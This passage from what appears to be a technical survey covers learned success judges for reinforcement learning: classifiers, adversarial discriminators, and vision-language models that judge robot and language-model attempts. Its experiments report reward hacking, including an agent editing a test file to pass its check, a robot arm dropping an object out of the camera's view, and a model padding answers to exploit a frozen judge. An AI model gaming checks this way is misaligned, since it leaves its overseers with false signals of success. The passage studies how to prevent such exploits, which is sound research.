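| Book into shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The mug run lasted about 6,200 steps, so the user labelled roughly one state in 250. This small amount of labelling made the difference between never succeeding and succeeding in every trial.

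The questions have a different effect in the last column. VICE already treats every visited state as a negative, so the user's answer changes the training set only when it is "yes", which adds a success example. The improvement over VICE alone therefore came from these new success examples, which VICE would otherwise have used only as negatives.

The same team's simulated experiments suggest a second cause for the column of zeros, besides exploitation. In simulation, they could also train an agent on the simulator's own verdict of success, which is always correct. On a task of opening a cabinet door, this agent failed in four runs out of five, and so did the agent trained on the classifier without questions. Neither got enough guidance to find the goal. The experiments on the real arm had no such comparison, so some of those zeros may also be due to a lack of guidance.

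Singh and colleagues tried to make the guidance smoother. A neural network's output tends to jump from "no" to "yes" over a tiny change in the picture, which makes log p close to a yes-or-no reward. So they also trained the classifier on blends of success and failure pictures. A blend of 70% success and 30% failure, for instance, has the label 0.7. In simulation, blending helped greatly with the door and with picking up a ball, but slightly hurt pushing.

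The other two tasks show the advantages of a classifier over simpler goals. The success pictures for the bookshelf showed books in different slots, and the trained arm usually chose the nearest slot, whereas a single goal picture would have sent it to the same slot every time. For the cloth, the team also wrote a reward by hand, based on the gripper's distance from its final position. With that reward, the gripper went straight to the right place without draping the cloth over the box.

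### Classifiers on real robots since 2019

The method became a standard part of robot learning when software packages began to include it. In *SERL*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) released a package that lets the user choose between a fixed classifier with the reward log p, VICE and a handwritten reward. They trained a Franka arm on three tasks, with 20 demonstrations of each. Routing a cable into a tight clip took 31 minutes with a fixed classifier. Moving an object between two bins took 105 minutes for two policies, each with its own reward. One carried the object across and the other brought it back, so nobody had to reset the scene. The third task, inserting a component into a circuit board, used a handwritten reward. Every policy succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials.

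Its successor, HIL-SERL, relies on more human help. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. An operator first drives the arm by remote control to collect about 200 pictures of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes about five minutes. The classifier trained on these pictures is usually more than 95% accurate on held-out ones, and the operator adds more examples if it produces false positives or negatives. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. While the agent practises, the operator takes over whenever it gets stuck, and needs to do so less often as the agent improves.

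HIL-SERL uses the yes-or-no reward. Most policies needed between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, including those for pushing a memory card into a computer's motherboard (1.5 hours) and whipping one block out of a Jenga tower (1.25 hours). Threading a timing belt over two pulleys took 6 hours. After training, every policy succeeded in all 100 of its trials. Policies that only imitated human control averaged 49.7%, though for most tasks they had as much human data as the reinforcement learners. The reinforcement learners were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6, which the team attributes to the discount.

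The demonstrations and corrections must partly explain why these results are so much better than the zeros from 2019, since the classifier was again an ordinary one and nobody answered questions about high-scoring states. On the three tasks where the team removed both forms of guidance, success fell to 0%, so an accurate classifier was far from enough by itself. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the agent reached 100% at flipping an object in a pan, 48% at inserting the memory card and 0% at assembling a car dashboard.

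Human help probably also makes it harder for the agent to exploit mistakes in the frozen classifier, although the experiments did not measure this separately. Half of every training batch comes from a store of demonstrations and corrections, which keeps the agent close to behaviour that a person chose. The team crops the camera pictures to the area that matters, which removes many of the ways a picture could differ from the classifier's training examples. A person also watches the practice and can see if the arm starts collecting reward without doing the task.

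The 1,200 pictures come from about 100 seconds of motion, or 12 a second, so a ten-second attempt contains about 120. Even at 95% accuracy, the classifier would misjudge six of these if its errors were spread evenly. Most errors presumably fall near the moment of completion, where they do less harm.

Later work has kept this approach. *ReF-HIL* (2026) covers five tasks on a UR5e arm, again starting each with 20 demonstrations and continuing with human corrections, and HIL-SERL is one of its baselines. LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, includes a port of HIL-SERL, though a hobbyist's account, *Learnings from deploying Human in the Loop Reinforcement Learning (HIL-SERL) on SO-101*, mentions many small bugs that needed fixing before training could start. The *Reward Model Guide* for RLinf, another training framework, describes a classifier that learns from single images with yes-or-no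 labels, and a newer option that gives a vision-language model five frames from two cameras and adds a third label, "unclear".

### Learning without a separate judge

A success classifier scores the current image, and the agent must still learn which actions lead to a high-scoring one. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) combines these two steps in a method called recursive classification. It trains a single classifier C(s, a) to estimate whether the agent will later succeed if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. C is therefore a kind of value function, learned from success examples without first learning a reward function.

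Training repeats three steps:

1. Take a success example, let the policy pick an action there, and move C towards 1. This step has a small weight, 1 − γ, where γ is the discount.
2. Take a recorded step in which action a led from state s to state s′. Let the policy pick an action a′ in s′, and compute the odds w that C gives to success from there. Then move C(s, a) towards a target slightly below C(s′, a′), with weight 1 + γw.
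3. Adjust the policy towards actions for which C is higher.

In symbols, the odds and the target in the second step are

$$w = \frac{C(s', a')}{1 - C(s', a')}, \qquad \text{target} = \frac{\gamma w}{1 + \gamma w}$$

Suppose γ is 0.99 and C(s′, a′) is 0.2. The odds are then 0.25 and the target for the earlier step is 0.198, only slightly below the later step's value. As the update is repeated over many recorded steps, the effect of the success examples spreads backwards through the states that lead to them. If the later step's odds are near zero, the earlier step's target is near zero too.

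If C were perfect, its odds would equal the probability of success at a future moment, with later moments counting for less. They would satisfy

$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1 - C(s,a)} = (1-\gamma)\,p(\text{success} \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C(s',a')}{1 - C(s',a')}\right]$$

The first term on the right is the implied reward, which is the probability scaled by 1 − γ, without a logarithm. The program never computes this reward. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the method converges when the states are few enough to list in a table, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

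The hardest test was a simulated task of picking up a hammer and driving a nail into a board. The agent learned it from 200 success examples, taken from the final moments of human demonstrations, with no example of how to grip or swing the hammer. VICE and the other methods in the comparison, most of which learned a reward first, made no progress. The comparison used the task's standard handwritten reward, averaged over five runs, rather than the percentage of nails driven in. For easier tasks, 20 examples were enough to learn to push an object, and one was enough to learn to open a drawer.

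With this method, the classifier's output is no longer a verdict on success, because C mixes the state of the world with the skill of the current policy. One therefore cannot use C to tell whether a recorded attempt succeeded, or measure its balanced accuracy as a judge. In principle one can recover the implied reward by subtracting γ times the next step's odds from the present odds, but Eysenbach and colleagues report that C's probabilities are poorly calibrated, which makes the result hard to trust. The hammering agent also worked from the simulator's numbers instead of pictures. With camera pictures, the method learned to reach for objects and to clear one off a table, but it failed on picture versions of the harder tasks.

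Eysenbach and colleagues also identified an assumption that affects every method that learns from success examples alone. The classifier's calculation is correct only if the person visits each state as often as the robot does, which earlier methods had assumed without stating it. Suppose a person tidies objects onto two equally good shelves and supplies equal numbers of pictures of each, while the robot's own data include the low shelf nine times as often as the high one. The classifier compares how often a state appears among the successes with how often it appears elsewhere, so it rates the high shelf nine times as likely to count as success. The robot would then struggle unnecessarily to reach the high shelf.

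Their solution is to plan for the worst case and train an agent to reach many of the success examples instead of only the easiest. Continual practice seems to encourage this anyway. In a small navigation test with two groups of success examples, an agent trained on a fixed set of data went straight to the nearer group. An agent that kept adding its recent attempts to the data visited both, probably because each visit to a group added more of its states to the ordinary data and so lowered their score.

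## A discriminator trained against the agent

The agent in that navigation test probably lowered the score of each group of examples by visiting it. An older family of methods uses this effect on purpose by training the judge with the agent's latest attempts as negative examples, so any score the agent learns to get starts to fall. Researchers call such a judge a discriminator because it learns to tell the given examples from the agent's attempts.

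### Two networks, updated in turn

Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent attempts the task with its current policy, and the program stores the states it visits.
2. The discriminator receives a batch in which half the states come from the given examples, with the label 1, and half come from the agent's recent attempts, with the label 0. An update reduces its cross-entropy on the batch.
3. The updated discriminator scores the agent's attempts, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise those scores.

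Suppose an agent training against a discriminator pushes the mug to 30 cm, the spot past the coaster that the frozen classifier overrated. The next batches of negatives contain many pictures of a mug at 30 cm and the success examples contain none, so the score there soon drops. The agent then moves to another overrated state, and later updates correct that score too, without anyone having to notice the mistakes or answer questions about them.

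### What the best discriminator computes

Take a single state s. Let p_examples be its density among the given examples, meaning the share of them that fall there, and p_agent its density among the agent's recent states. If D is the discriminator's output for s, the state adds this much to the cross-entropy:

$$L(s) = -\,p_{\text{examples}} \log D \;-\; p_{\text{agent}} \log (1 - D)$$

Raising D reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

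$$-\frac{p_{\text{examples}}}{D} + \frac{p_{\text{agent}}}{1 - D} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D = \frac{p_{\text{examples}}}{p_{\text{examples}} + p_{\text{agent}}}$$

This is the same ratio as for the fixed classifier, except that the agent's behaviour now determines one of the two quantities. Suppose half of the success examples show the mug in the middle of the coaster and half show it near the rim. The examples' density in the middle is then 0.5. As the agent learns to put the mug there, the best value of D changes:

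| Agent's density in the middle | Best D for the middle |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.33 |

The agent gets about half as much reward for the same success at a density of 0.50 as at 0.01. If it puts the mug in the middle every time, D falls to 0.33, while a mug near the rim, where this agent never puts it, would score 1. Both positions are successes, so a judge of success should score them equally.

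A discriminator therefore measures resemblance to the given examples, relative to what the agent already does, so it can give successes low scores and reward failures. An agent that completes the task in a way none of the examples show gets a score near 0. If a tenth of the examples are failures included by mistake, the agent earns reward for failing in the same way about a tenth of the time.

The falling reward is not necessarily harmful by itself. An ideal discriminator gives 0 to a mug on the floor, which appears in no example, so a success scored at 0.5 still earns more than a failure. But the formula assumes unlimited examples and a network that reaches the exact minimum of its loss. Most of the method's faults arise because real discriminators have limited examples and do not reach that minimum.

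### From generated pictures to instructions

The idea comes from image generation. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A discriminator learns to tell an image generator's pictures from real photographs, and the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator scores higher. In theory, training settles when the generated pictures have the same distribution as the photographs and the discriminator's output, D, is 0.5 for every image, real or generated.

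A generator can learn directly from how the discriminator's score changes with each pixel, but an agent usually cannot, because its actions affect the picture only through the world. In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon solved this by using the discriminator's output as a reward for reinforcement learning. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses an expert's demonstrations as examples, and the discriminator scores pairs of states and actions. Unlike plain copying, GAIL lets the agent learn from its own attempts, including those that depart from what the expert did. But it rewards the agent for matching the expert's method as well as the result.

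In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues published VICE, which replaced the demonstrations with examples of success, so the agent could find its own way to the goal. Singh and colleagues later combined VICE with questions to the user.

The same year, *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) added instructions. Its method, AGILE, trained an agent to move coloured blocks around a five-by-five grid. One instruction, for example, is to put a red circle directly above a blue square. The discriminator receives an instruction and a picture of the grid. Its positive examples are instructions paired with pictures of the grid after they have been carried out, and its negative examples are pictures from the agent's practice, paired with the instruction the agent had at the time. The agent gets a reward of 1 at each step where the discriminator's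 output, D, is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

A single discriminator covered all 990 instructions, and the agent reached a success rate of 99.5%. An agent trained on the simulator's always correct reward learned more slowly until Bahdanau and colleagues also trained it to predict rewards, which brought it to 99.9%. They suspect that the discriminator's early mistakes helped the first agent learn. During the first 20 million steps, the discriminator's false positive rate was between 20% and 50%, so it often rewarded the agent before the agent could complete an instruction. As the discriminator improved, it stopped rewarding many of the failures that a frozen discriminator would have kept rewarding.

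The discriminator also generalised. When the team left 10% of the instructions out of its training, the agent did as well on those as on the rest. When they later made red squares immovable, the agent's success on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%. Training the agent further with the old discriminator, now frozen, raised it to 69.3%. This partial recovery supports the idea that a discriminator can still be useful for training after the agent's old policy stops working well.

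AGILE needed many examples, though. With 8,000 pairs the agent succeeded about 60% of the time, and the best results took more than 100,000. The team then tried instructions to build shapes such as lines and circles, for which they chose not to write a reward formula. They checked the final state of 200 attempts by eye and found the right shape in 58%. The rate was 92% with four blocks on the grid and 24% with eight, where blocks of the wrong colour got in the way.

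### Successes labelled as failures

As an agent improves, more of its attempts succeed, but all of them still enter the discriminator's training data with the label 0. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) describes how this affects the discriminator. Early in training, only the expert succeeds, so the discriminator can reduce its loss by learning what success looks like. Once the agent succeeds too, success no longer distinguishes the expert's attempts from the agent's, and the discriminator can reduce its loss further only by picking up accidental details of the demonstrations. It may then score a successful attempt as low as a failed one.

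They measured the damage in BabyAI, a simulated grid world with instructions such as "go to the yellow key". In one version of GAIL, they used the simulator's ground-truth check to remove the agent's successes from the discriminator's negatives. The agent itself never received the result of this check. They also compared plain copying of the demonstrations and a repair of their own that needs no ground truth. These are the success rates with the smallest sets of demonstrations, averaged over three runs:

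| Task | Demonstrations (approx.) | Plain copying | GAIL | GAIL, successes removed | Żołna and colleagues' repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 2,000 | 67.3% | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Pick up an object at a given location | 5,500 | 65.2% | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Put one object next to another | 3,900 | 26.8% | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |

The two GAIL columns differed only in whether the mislabelled successes were removed, which is strong evidence that those labels caused the gap between them. The gap was much smaller with 64 times as many demonstrations, when ordinary GAIL reached between 94.9% and 98.7%.

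Their repair pairs each of the agent's attempts with a different, randomly chosen instruction before using it as a negative. For example, an attempt that correctly reached the yellow key has almost certainly failed at "go to the blue ball". But the room may not contain a blue ball, and the discriminator could then detect the swap from the instruction and the room alone. So a second discriminator learns to separate complete demonstrations from the same demonstrations cut short, and the agent's reward is averaged over the two. Lee and colleagues later made failures for RoboReward in much the same two ways. Both changes bring the discriminators closer to judging success, because the labels now depend on whether an attempt fits its instruction and reaches the end.

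AGILE uses a cruder remedy, which is to rank the agent's states by D before each update and discard the highest-scored ones as probable successes. Discarding the top 75% and using the rest as negatives worked best. Each attempt lasts 30 steps, so an agent that finishes at step 10 spends about two-thirds of its time in states that satisfy the instruction. If the ranking is right, discarding the top 75% removes all of these. When less was discarded, the agent learned faster at first but got worse after 100 to 200 million steps.

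The drawback is that the discriminator's own scores determine which states are discarded. A mug at 30 cm with a score of 0.99 would be among the first discarded, although it is exactly the negative that the discriminator needs for training. Bahdanau and colleagues warn that discarding too much can remove the most informative negatives, and they recommend tuning the discarded share for each task.

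### Treating attempts as unlabelled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, changed the loss instead. They treat the agent's attempts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. If a share η of the agent's states are successes, and these resemble the given examples, then the examples can be used to estimate how much of the loss on the agent's data comes from successes. Subtracting that amount leaves the loss on the failures. With D high for success, the loss is

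$$L = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{ex}}[-\log D] + \max\!\Big(-\beta,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ag}}[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{ex}}[-\log(1-D)]\Big)$$

where 𝔼_ex is the average over the examples, 𝔼_ag is the average over the agent's states, and β is zero or a small positive number.

Suppose 40% of the agent's states are successes, and the discriminator correctly gives 0.9 to every success and 0.1 to every failure. Each success then has a loss of 2.303 and each failure a loss of 0.105. The average loss is 0.984, nearly all of it from successes that the discriminator scored correctly. The term to subtract is 0.4 × 2.303, or 0.921, which leaves the 0.063 contributed by the failures.

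A large network can memorise the examples and push D on them towards 1, which would make the subtracted term grow without limit. The maximum sets a floor at −β so that the network can't keep lowering the loss this way.

Xu and Denil tested the loss on simulated tasks, using discriminators that worked from camera images. They used 50 demonstrations for walking and for lifting a toy banana with a robot arm, and 200 for stacking one cube on another. On walking, ordinary GAIL already came close to the expert. On lifting, the agent trained with the new loss came close to the expert and learned faster than with GAIL. On stacking, it did much better than with GAIL but still fell short of the expert.

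They also tested both discriminators on demonstrations held out from training. As the agent improved, GAIL's discriminator accepted fewer and fewer of these but still accepted all of its training demonstrations, so it was memorising them. The discriminator with the new loss kept accepting both sets.

The user still has to choose η, which means guessing how often the agent succeeds. On the lifting task, the discriminator rejected everything when η was low and passed everything when it was high, and 0.5 worked best. The agent's true success rate rises during training, but Xu and Denil kept η fixed and left a better method to future work.

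### Cues that have nothing to do with the task

Sometimes the discriminator can separate the two sources from the start. If the user takes all the success pictures in the morning and the robot practises in the afternoon, the discriminator can tell the pictures apart by the light alone, as in the tank story. Here, the agent cannot change the daylight, so its reward stays low whatever it does with the mug, and it learns nothing.

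Xu and Denil built a case like this by giving the other objects on the table different shapes in the demonstrations than in the agent's practice. The positive-unlabelled loss did better than the ordinary one here too, because it penalises a discriminator less for accepting some of the agent's states. Randomly changing the images' brightness, contrast and cropping also helps, by making daylight a less useful cue. Ordinary GAIL needed such changes to work at all on the arm tasks. In Paul Christiano's "meeting halfway", the person who supplies the examples would also adjust them towards what the agent can produce.

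The same loss can help stop an agent from exploiting a frozen judge. Xu and Denil trained a reward model on labelled states, then trained a discriminator to recognise states like the labelled ones, with the agent's states as unlabelled data. The agent received the predicted reward only in states where the discriminator's output was above 0.5. Without this restriction, a simulated walker held a walking pose without moving, and a robot arm dropped a banana outside the camera's view and still collected reward. With it, the arm learned to lift about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

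### Rewards that favour long or short attempts

Discriminator rewards have the same sign problem as p and log p. GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it can favour long attempts, as p does. A reward of log D can favour short ones because it is never positive.

The two are easy to confuse. Bahdanau and colleagues first described GAIL's reward as log D but later corrected this in an appendix. Ho and Ermon had trained their discriminator to give high values to the agent, the reverse of the later convention, and their agent minimised a cost instead of maximising a reward.

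In 2018, Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues showed that the sign of the reward can make GAIL look better or worse than it is, depending on whether long or short attempts suit the task. They fixed this by having the discriminator also score what follows the end of an attempt, so that stopping early has a learned value instead of an automatic zero. Żołna and colleagues avoided the problem by rewarding the agent only once, at the end of each attempt.

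### A student and a teacher's answers

Since 2025, researchers have applied the method to language models. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to answer like OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, which returns text but not the probabilities used to generate it. In their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), the small model, or student, is the agent, and the examples are answers from GPT-5-Chat, the teacher, to about 200,000 prompts. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output for a score. For each prompt, it compares the teacher's answer with the student's, using the same formula as the preference model for the backflip, and learns to score the teacher's higher. The student's reward is the score of its own answer.

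GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, graded the results. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after plain copying of the teacher's answers and 52.1 after GAD. The teacher scored 51.7. These differences are small, and the team used the same kind of score to choose which saved version of each student to report. But GAD scored higher than copying for all five students on all four test sets. In almost every comparison, human graders preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and preferred the alternative's less than 30% of the time.

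Chi and colleagues also tested whether the discriminator has to keep learning. They trained one on a student's answers for two passes through the data, froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the frozen discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's. Training remained stable when the discriminator kept learning. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that retraining the judge can prevent this kind of exploitation.

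The two networks also have to start out well matched. GAD begins with a warm-up in which the student learns to copy the teacher and the discriminator trains on the student's answers. Without the discriminator's warm-up, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 instead of 50.8, slightly below the 49.2 from copying alone. *TAD* (2026) applies a similar method to robot policies without a separate warm-up, using a discriminator that works on features of the robot's attempts.

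A discriminator can also forget how to detect earlier failures as it trains. If the student stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer, the new negatives are all refusals, and the discriminator gets little training against invented facts. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) therefore fills half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training. This improved results by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over using fresh negatives, as GAD does, and the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once during training instead of six times.

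They also proved what the best score is for a discriminator that compares answers in pairs. For a given prompt it is

$$r(y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{p_{\text{student}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while the student does the reverse. A's score is then 2.77 higher than B's, so the student learns to give A more often. Once the student also gives A 80% of the time, the two scores are equal.

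Suppose that A is correct, B is a mistake, and the student chooses A 95% of the time. A's term is log(0.80/0.95), or −0.17, and B's is log(0.20/0.05), or 1.39. The mistake gets a higher reward until the student makes it as often as the teacher does, so a perfect discriminator would hold the student to the teacher's 20% error rate.

### An expert's answer for comparison

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) used a discriminator to teach reasoning, with a method called RARO. One language model is both the agent and the judge. As the agent, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the judge, it reasons about this answer and an expert's answer to the same question, then either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie.

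The judge gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the agent gets 1 when the judge picks the agent's. If the judge declares a tie, both get a reward between 0 and 1. In one setting the team tested, the judge got 0.55 for a tie, so it did better to declare one whenever its chance of picking correctly was below 55%. Without this option, a judge facing two equally good answers could only guess, and the agent's reward would be random. The program also keeps old answers and mixes them into the judge's later training, much as Ma and colleagues did.

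The team compared RARO with several methods that had the same expert answers and with ordinary reinforcement learning on a ground-truth check:

| Task and model size | Before training | Best other method without a check | RARO | With a ground-truth check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics problems, 7 billion | 44.2% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
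| Poems that beat the expert's, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

A program checked the answers in the first two rows, but GPT-5 judged the poems, so the last row depends on another learned judge. The discriminator provided most of the benefit of a ground-truth check on the number puzzle and a little over half on the mathematics problems.

Mathematics suits this method unusually well because an agent whose result matches a correct expert's is also correct, so resembling the expert is nearly the same as succeeding. The judge's design also mattered. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 41.3% on the mathematics problems, but only 36.9% when the judge was given one answer at a time, 35.9% when the judge did not reason before deciding, and 35.4% when the program did not keep old answers.

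### A discriminator joined to a check

If resemblance and success differ, a designer can reward both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiplied them:

$$\text{reward} = (1 \text{ if the output passes the check, otherwise } 0) \times D$$

A correct output receives more reward if it resembles the demonstrations, but a failed output receives none, however human it looks. The agent and the discriminator start as copies of the same language model, and the discriminator has an extra output for D.

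The first test was repairing faulty programs, with 22,000 human repairs as training examples and unit tests to check the results. The method raised the share of successful repairs from 50% to 65%. An agent rewarded only for passing the tests did about as well, but it rewrote whole programs despite instructions not to. The agent trained with the discriminator made edits about as small as the human ones.

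Damani and colleagues also trained an agent on the discriminator alone. The agent learned to make small edits, but its repairs weren't correct any more often. RARO's discriminator did raise accuracy without a check, probably because it reasons before deciding and is given an expert's answer to the same question for comparison. A discriminator that scores one program at a time can learn the size of a typical repair much more easily than it can learn whether a repair works.

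In the second test, the agent wrote stories, and the check was a language model that compared each story with a human one. The share of stories that GPT-5.5, a stronger model, judged better than the human story rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the check alone did slightly better by this measure, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories.

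In the third experiment, the agent had to write a short program that solved an arithmetic puzzle and return it with an unchanged test file, but it could pass the check by altering the file. With the check alone as the reward, over 96% of its outputs eventually exploited this, even with a KL penalty. With the discriminator, the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, almost as high as for an agent trained with a test it could not alter.

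The demonstrations came from an OpenAI model, o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated too. The formula for the best discriminator shows why cheating still did not take over. Suppose all outputs pass the check and are either honest or cheating. If the agent cheats 96% of the time, D is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.96), or 0.09, for a cheating output and 0.90/(0.90 + 0.04), or 0.96, for an honest one. The same effect that lowers the reward for a common success lowers the reward for a common exploit in this case.

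By the same formula, an agent that cheats only 1% of the time would get 0.91 for cheating and 0.48 for honesty, which should push it back towards 10%. The experiment did better than that, so the real discriminator was not the ideal one. Damani and colleagues expect their method to help when the demonstrations contain the behaviour people want, but they do not claim that it will always prevent cheating.

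Multiplying the two rewards was important here. Adding them instead meant that a cheating output could still earn 1 for passing the check after the discriminator had learned to reject it. For program repair, adding worked about as well as multiplying.

The discriminator's input also mattered a great deal for the stories. When it read complete stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the agent's stories swung up and down as each network adapted to the other. The team therefore had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, describe the plot, style and tone of each story, and trained the discriminator on these descriptions instead. Training became more stable, and the stories did better on the check.

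## Vision-language models as judges of robot attempts

A success classifier needs pictures of each new task, and a discriminator needs examples and constant retraining. A vision-language model can use its pretraining instead, so the user only has to supply frames from the attempt and ask whether the robot carried out the instruction.

### From frames to a verdict

The model cuts each frame into small patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and processes these numbers together with the words of the question. It then computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose that after a video of the drawer task it assigns a probability of 0.55 to "yes", 0.40 to "no" and 0.05 to all other tokens combined.

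The simplest approach is to let the model write its answer. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55, it will probably write "yes", as it would at 0.99, so the written answer loses the difference between the two. A user with access to the probabilities can treat 0.55 as a score and choose the cut-off that works best. The user can also ask the model for a percentage of progress at each frame, which gives the agent some reward before it finishes the task.

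Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) took the first approach in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*. They fine-tuned Flamingo, a DeepMind model, on human-labelled clips, rewriting each label as a yes-or-no question. The clips came from a simulated household, a real robot arm and people's first-person videos. In the first two settings, the fine-tuned model did better than purpose-built detectors when the wording or the visual conditions differed from those in training. The first-person videos were much harder. Flamingo still needed labels, but a single model could now take any task that can be described in a sentence.

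### The probability of "True"

Newer models can do without the labels, but the method of reading the verdict makes a large difference. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, show a model the video, state that it shows a robot completing the instruction, and ask whether the statement is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the next token is "True":

$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to time } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

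They compared this with Generative Value Learning (GVL), an earlier method in which the model receives the frames in shuffled order and writes a progress percentage for each. Using successful demonstrations from 33 robot datasets, they measured the rank correlation between the predicted progress and the true order of the frames. A correlation of 1 means the score rises at every step. With Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.218 for written percentages and 0.874 for the probability of "True". The model evidently contained information about progress that its written numbers did not reliably reflect.

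A score that tracked only elapsed time would get 1 on this measure, so Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models' scores depend on the instruction. They paired each of 20 videos with each of 20 instructions and rescaled each video's scores to add up to 1. By chance, the correct instruction would get 0.05. Qwen3-VL-8B gave it 0.420 on average, and Robometer gave it 0.149. This weak dependence on the instruction may explain why Robometer's scores so poorly distinguish the middle drawer from the wrong one.

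The score is sensitive to the format of the question, which should not matter. For open models, Chen and colleagues sent the question as plain text. When they put the same question into the format that these models use for conversations, the average correlation on three sets of recordings fell from 0.945 to 0.500 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.652 to 0.523 for Molmo2-8B. Google's interface for Gemini 2.5 Pro always applies a conversation format, which may be why that model did worse with this method (0.430) than with written percentages (0.572).

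The choice of answer word matters too. The team picked "True" because its probability differed most between successful and failed attempts, so even this training-free method needed some labelled attempts to set up. Scoring the probability of the whole instruction given the video worked less well. The team suspects that if the instruction is to peel an apple, the word "apple" becomes probable as soon as an apple is in view, whether or not anyone has peeled it.

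### What an AUROC of 0.965 measures

For judging whole attempts, Chen and colleagues used a combined score. Let m be log p(True) − log p(False) for one portion of the video, always starting from the first frame. The score is

$$s = z\big(\bar m_{\text{last three}} - \bar m_{\text{first three}}\big) + z\big(\log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})\big)$$

The first term compares the three longest portions with the three shortest. The second comes from a separate question about the complete video. The function z subtracts each term's average over all the test attempts and divides by its spread, so the two terms count about equally.

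The test used 279 attempts from one collection, 150 successful and 129 failed. Qwen3-VL-32B reached an AUROC of 0.965, which means it scored the success higher in about 18,670 of the 19,350 possible pairs of one success and one failure. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.939, and Robometer reached 0.930.

These figures measure how well the score ranks attempts, but a robot that has just finished one attempt needs a verdict on that attempt alone. This is difficult because z depends on the rest of the test set and because it is unclear where to put the cut-off. On the 150 successful attempts, the average log probability of "True" was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with a wrong one, or probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. A cut-off at 50% would therefore reject a typical success, even though the two averages are far apart.

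A judge can have a perfect AUROC but poor balanced accuracy. For example, if two successes score 0.20 and 0.15 and two failures score 0.02 and 0.01, the AUROC is 1 because both successes score higher than both failures. With a cut-off of 0.5, however, the judge rejects all four, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50.

### Judges trained on robot data

The other approach is to train a vision-language model specifically for judging. RoboReward is Qwen3-VL-8B fine-tuned to grade videos from 1 to 5, where 5 means that the robot completed the task. Many of the failures in its training data were made by editing good demonstrations, for example by cutting the video, so they do not show how real attempts go wrong, such as when a grasp slips.

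Robometer handles failures differently. One part of its training uses successful demonstrations, where the position of a frame in the video is a reasonable label for progress. That label makes no sense for a failed attempt. If the gripper drops the mug halfway and then pushes it around for ten seconds, nobody can say whether the final frame is 30% or 60% of the way there, but the attempt is clearly worse than one that succeeded. The second part of the training therefore teaches the model to predict which of two attempts at the same task is better, as in the backflip experiment. The training set holds more than a million attempts, including many failed ones. A separate output gives the probability of success that served as the reward in the drawer task.

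Both judges produced large improvements on real arms, but they might not beat a general model that was never trained on robot failures. One reason for doubt is that RoboJev was less accurate on recordings from unfamiliar laboratories.

### One collection and fourteen

Navasardyan and colleagues tested this on a larger scale with FailBench, which combines 12 collections of real recordings with two of simulated ones and keeps their original success labels. About three-quarters of the failures occurred naturally, and people staged or constructed most of the rest. The 13 judges were six general-purpose models, two trained for robot work in general, and five trained to detect failures.

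Gemini 3 Flash had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.77, followed by the open model Gemma 4 31B at 0.75. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.69, and RoboReward scored 0.62. Robometer was not among the 13 models tested. Gemini 3 Flash is a lighter model from 2025 and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the strongest models of late 2026 may score higher than 0.77.

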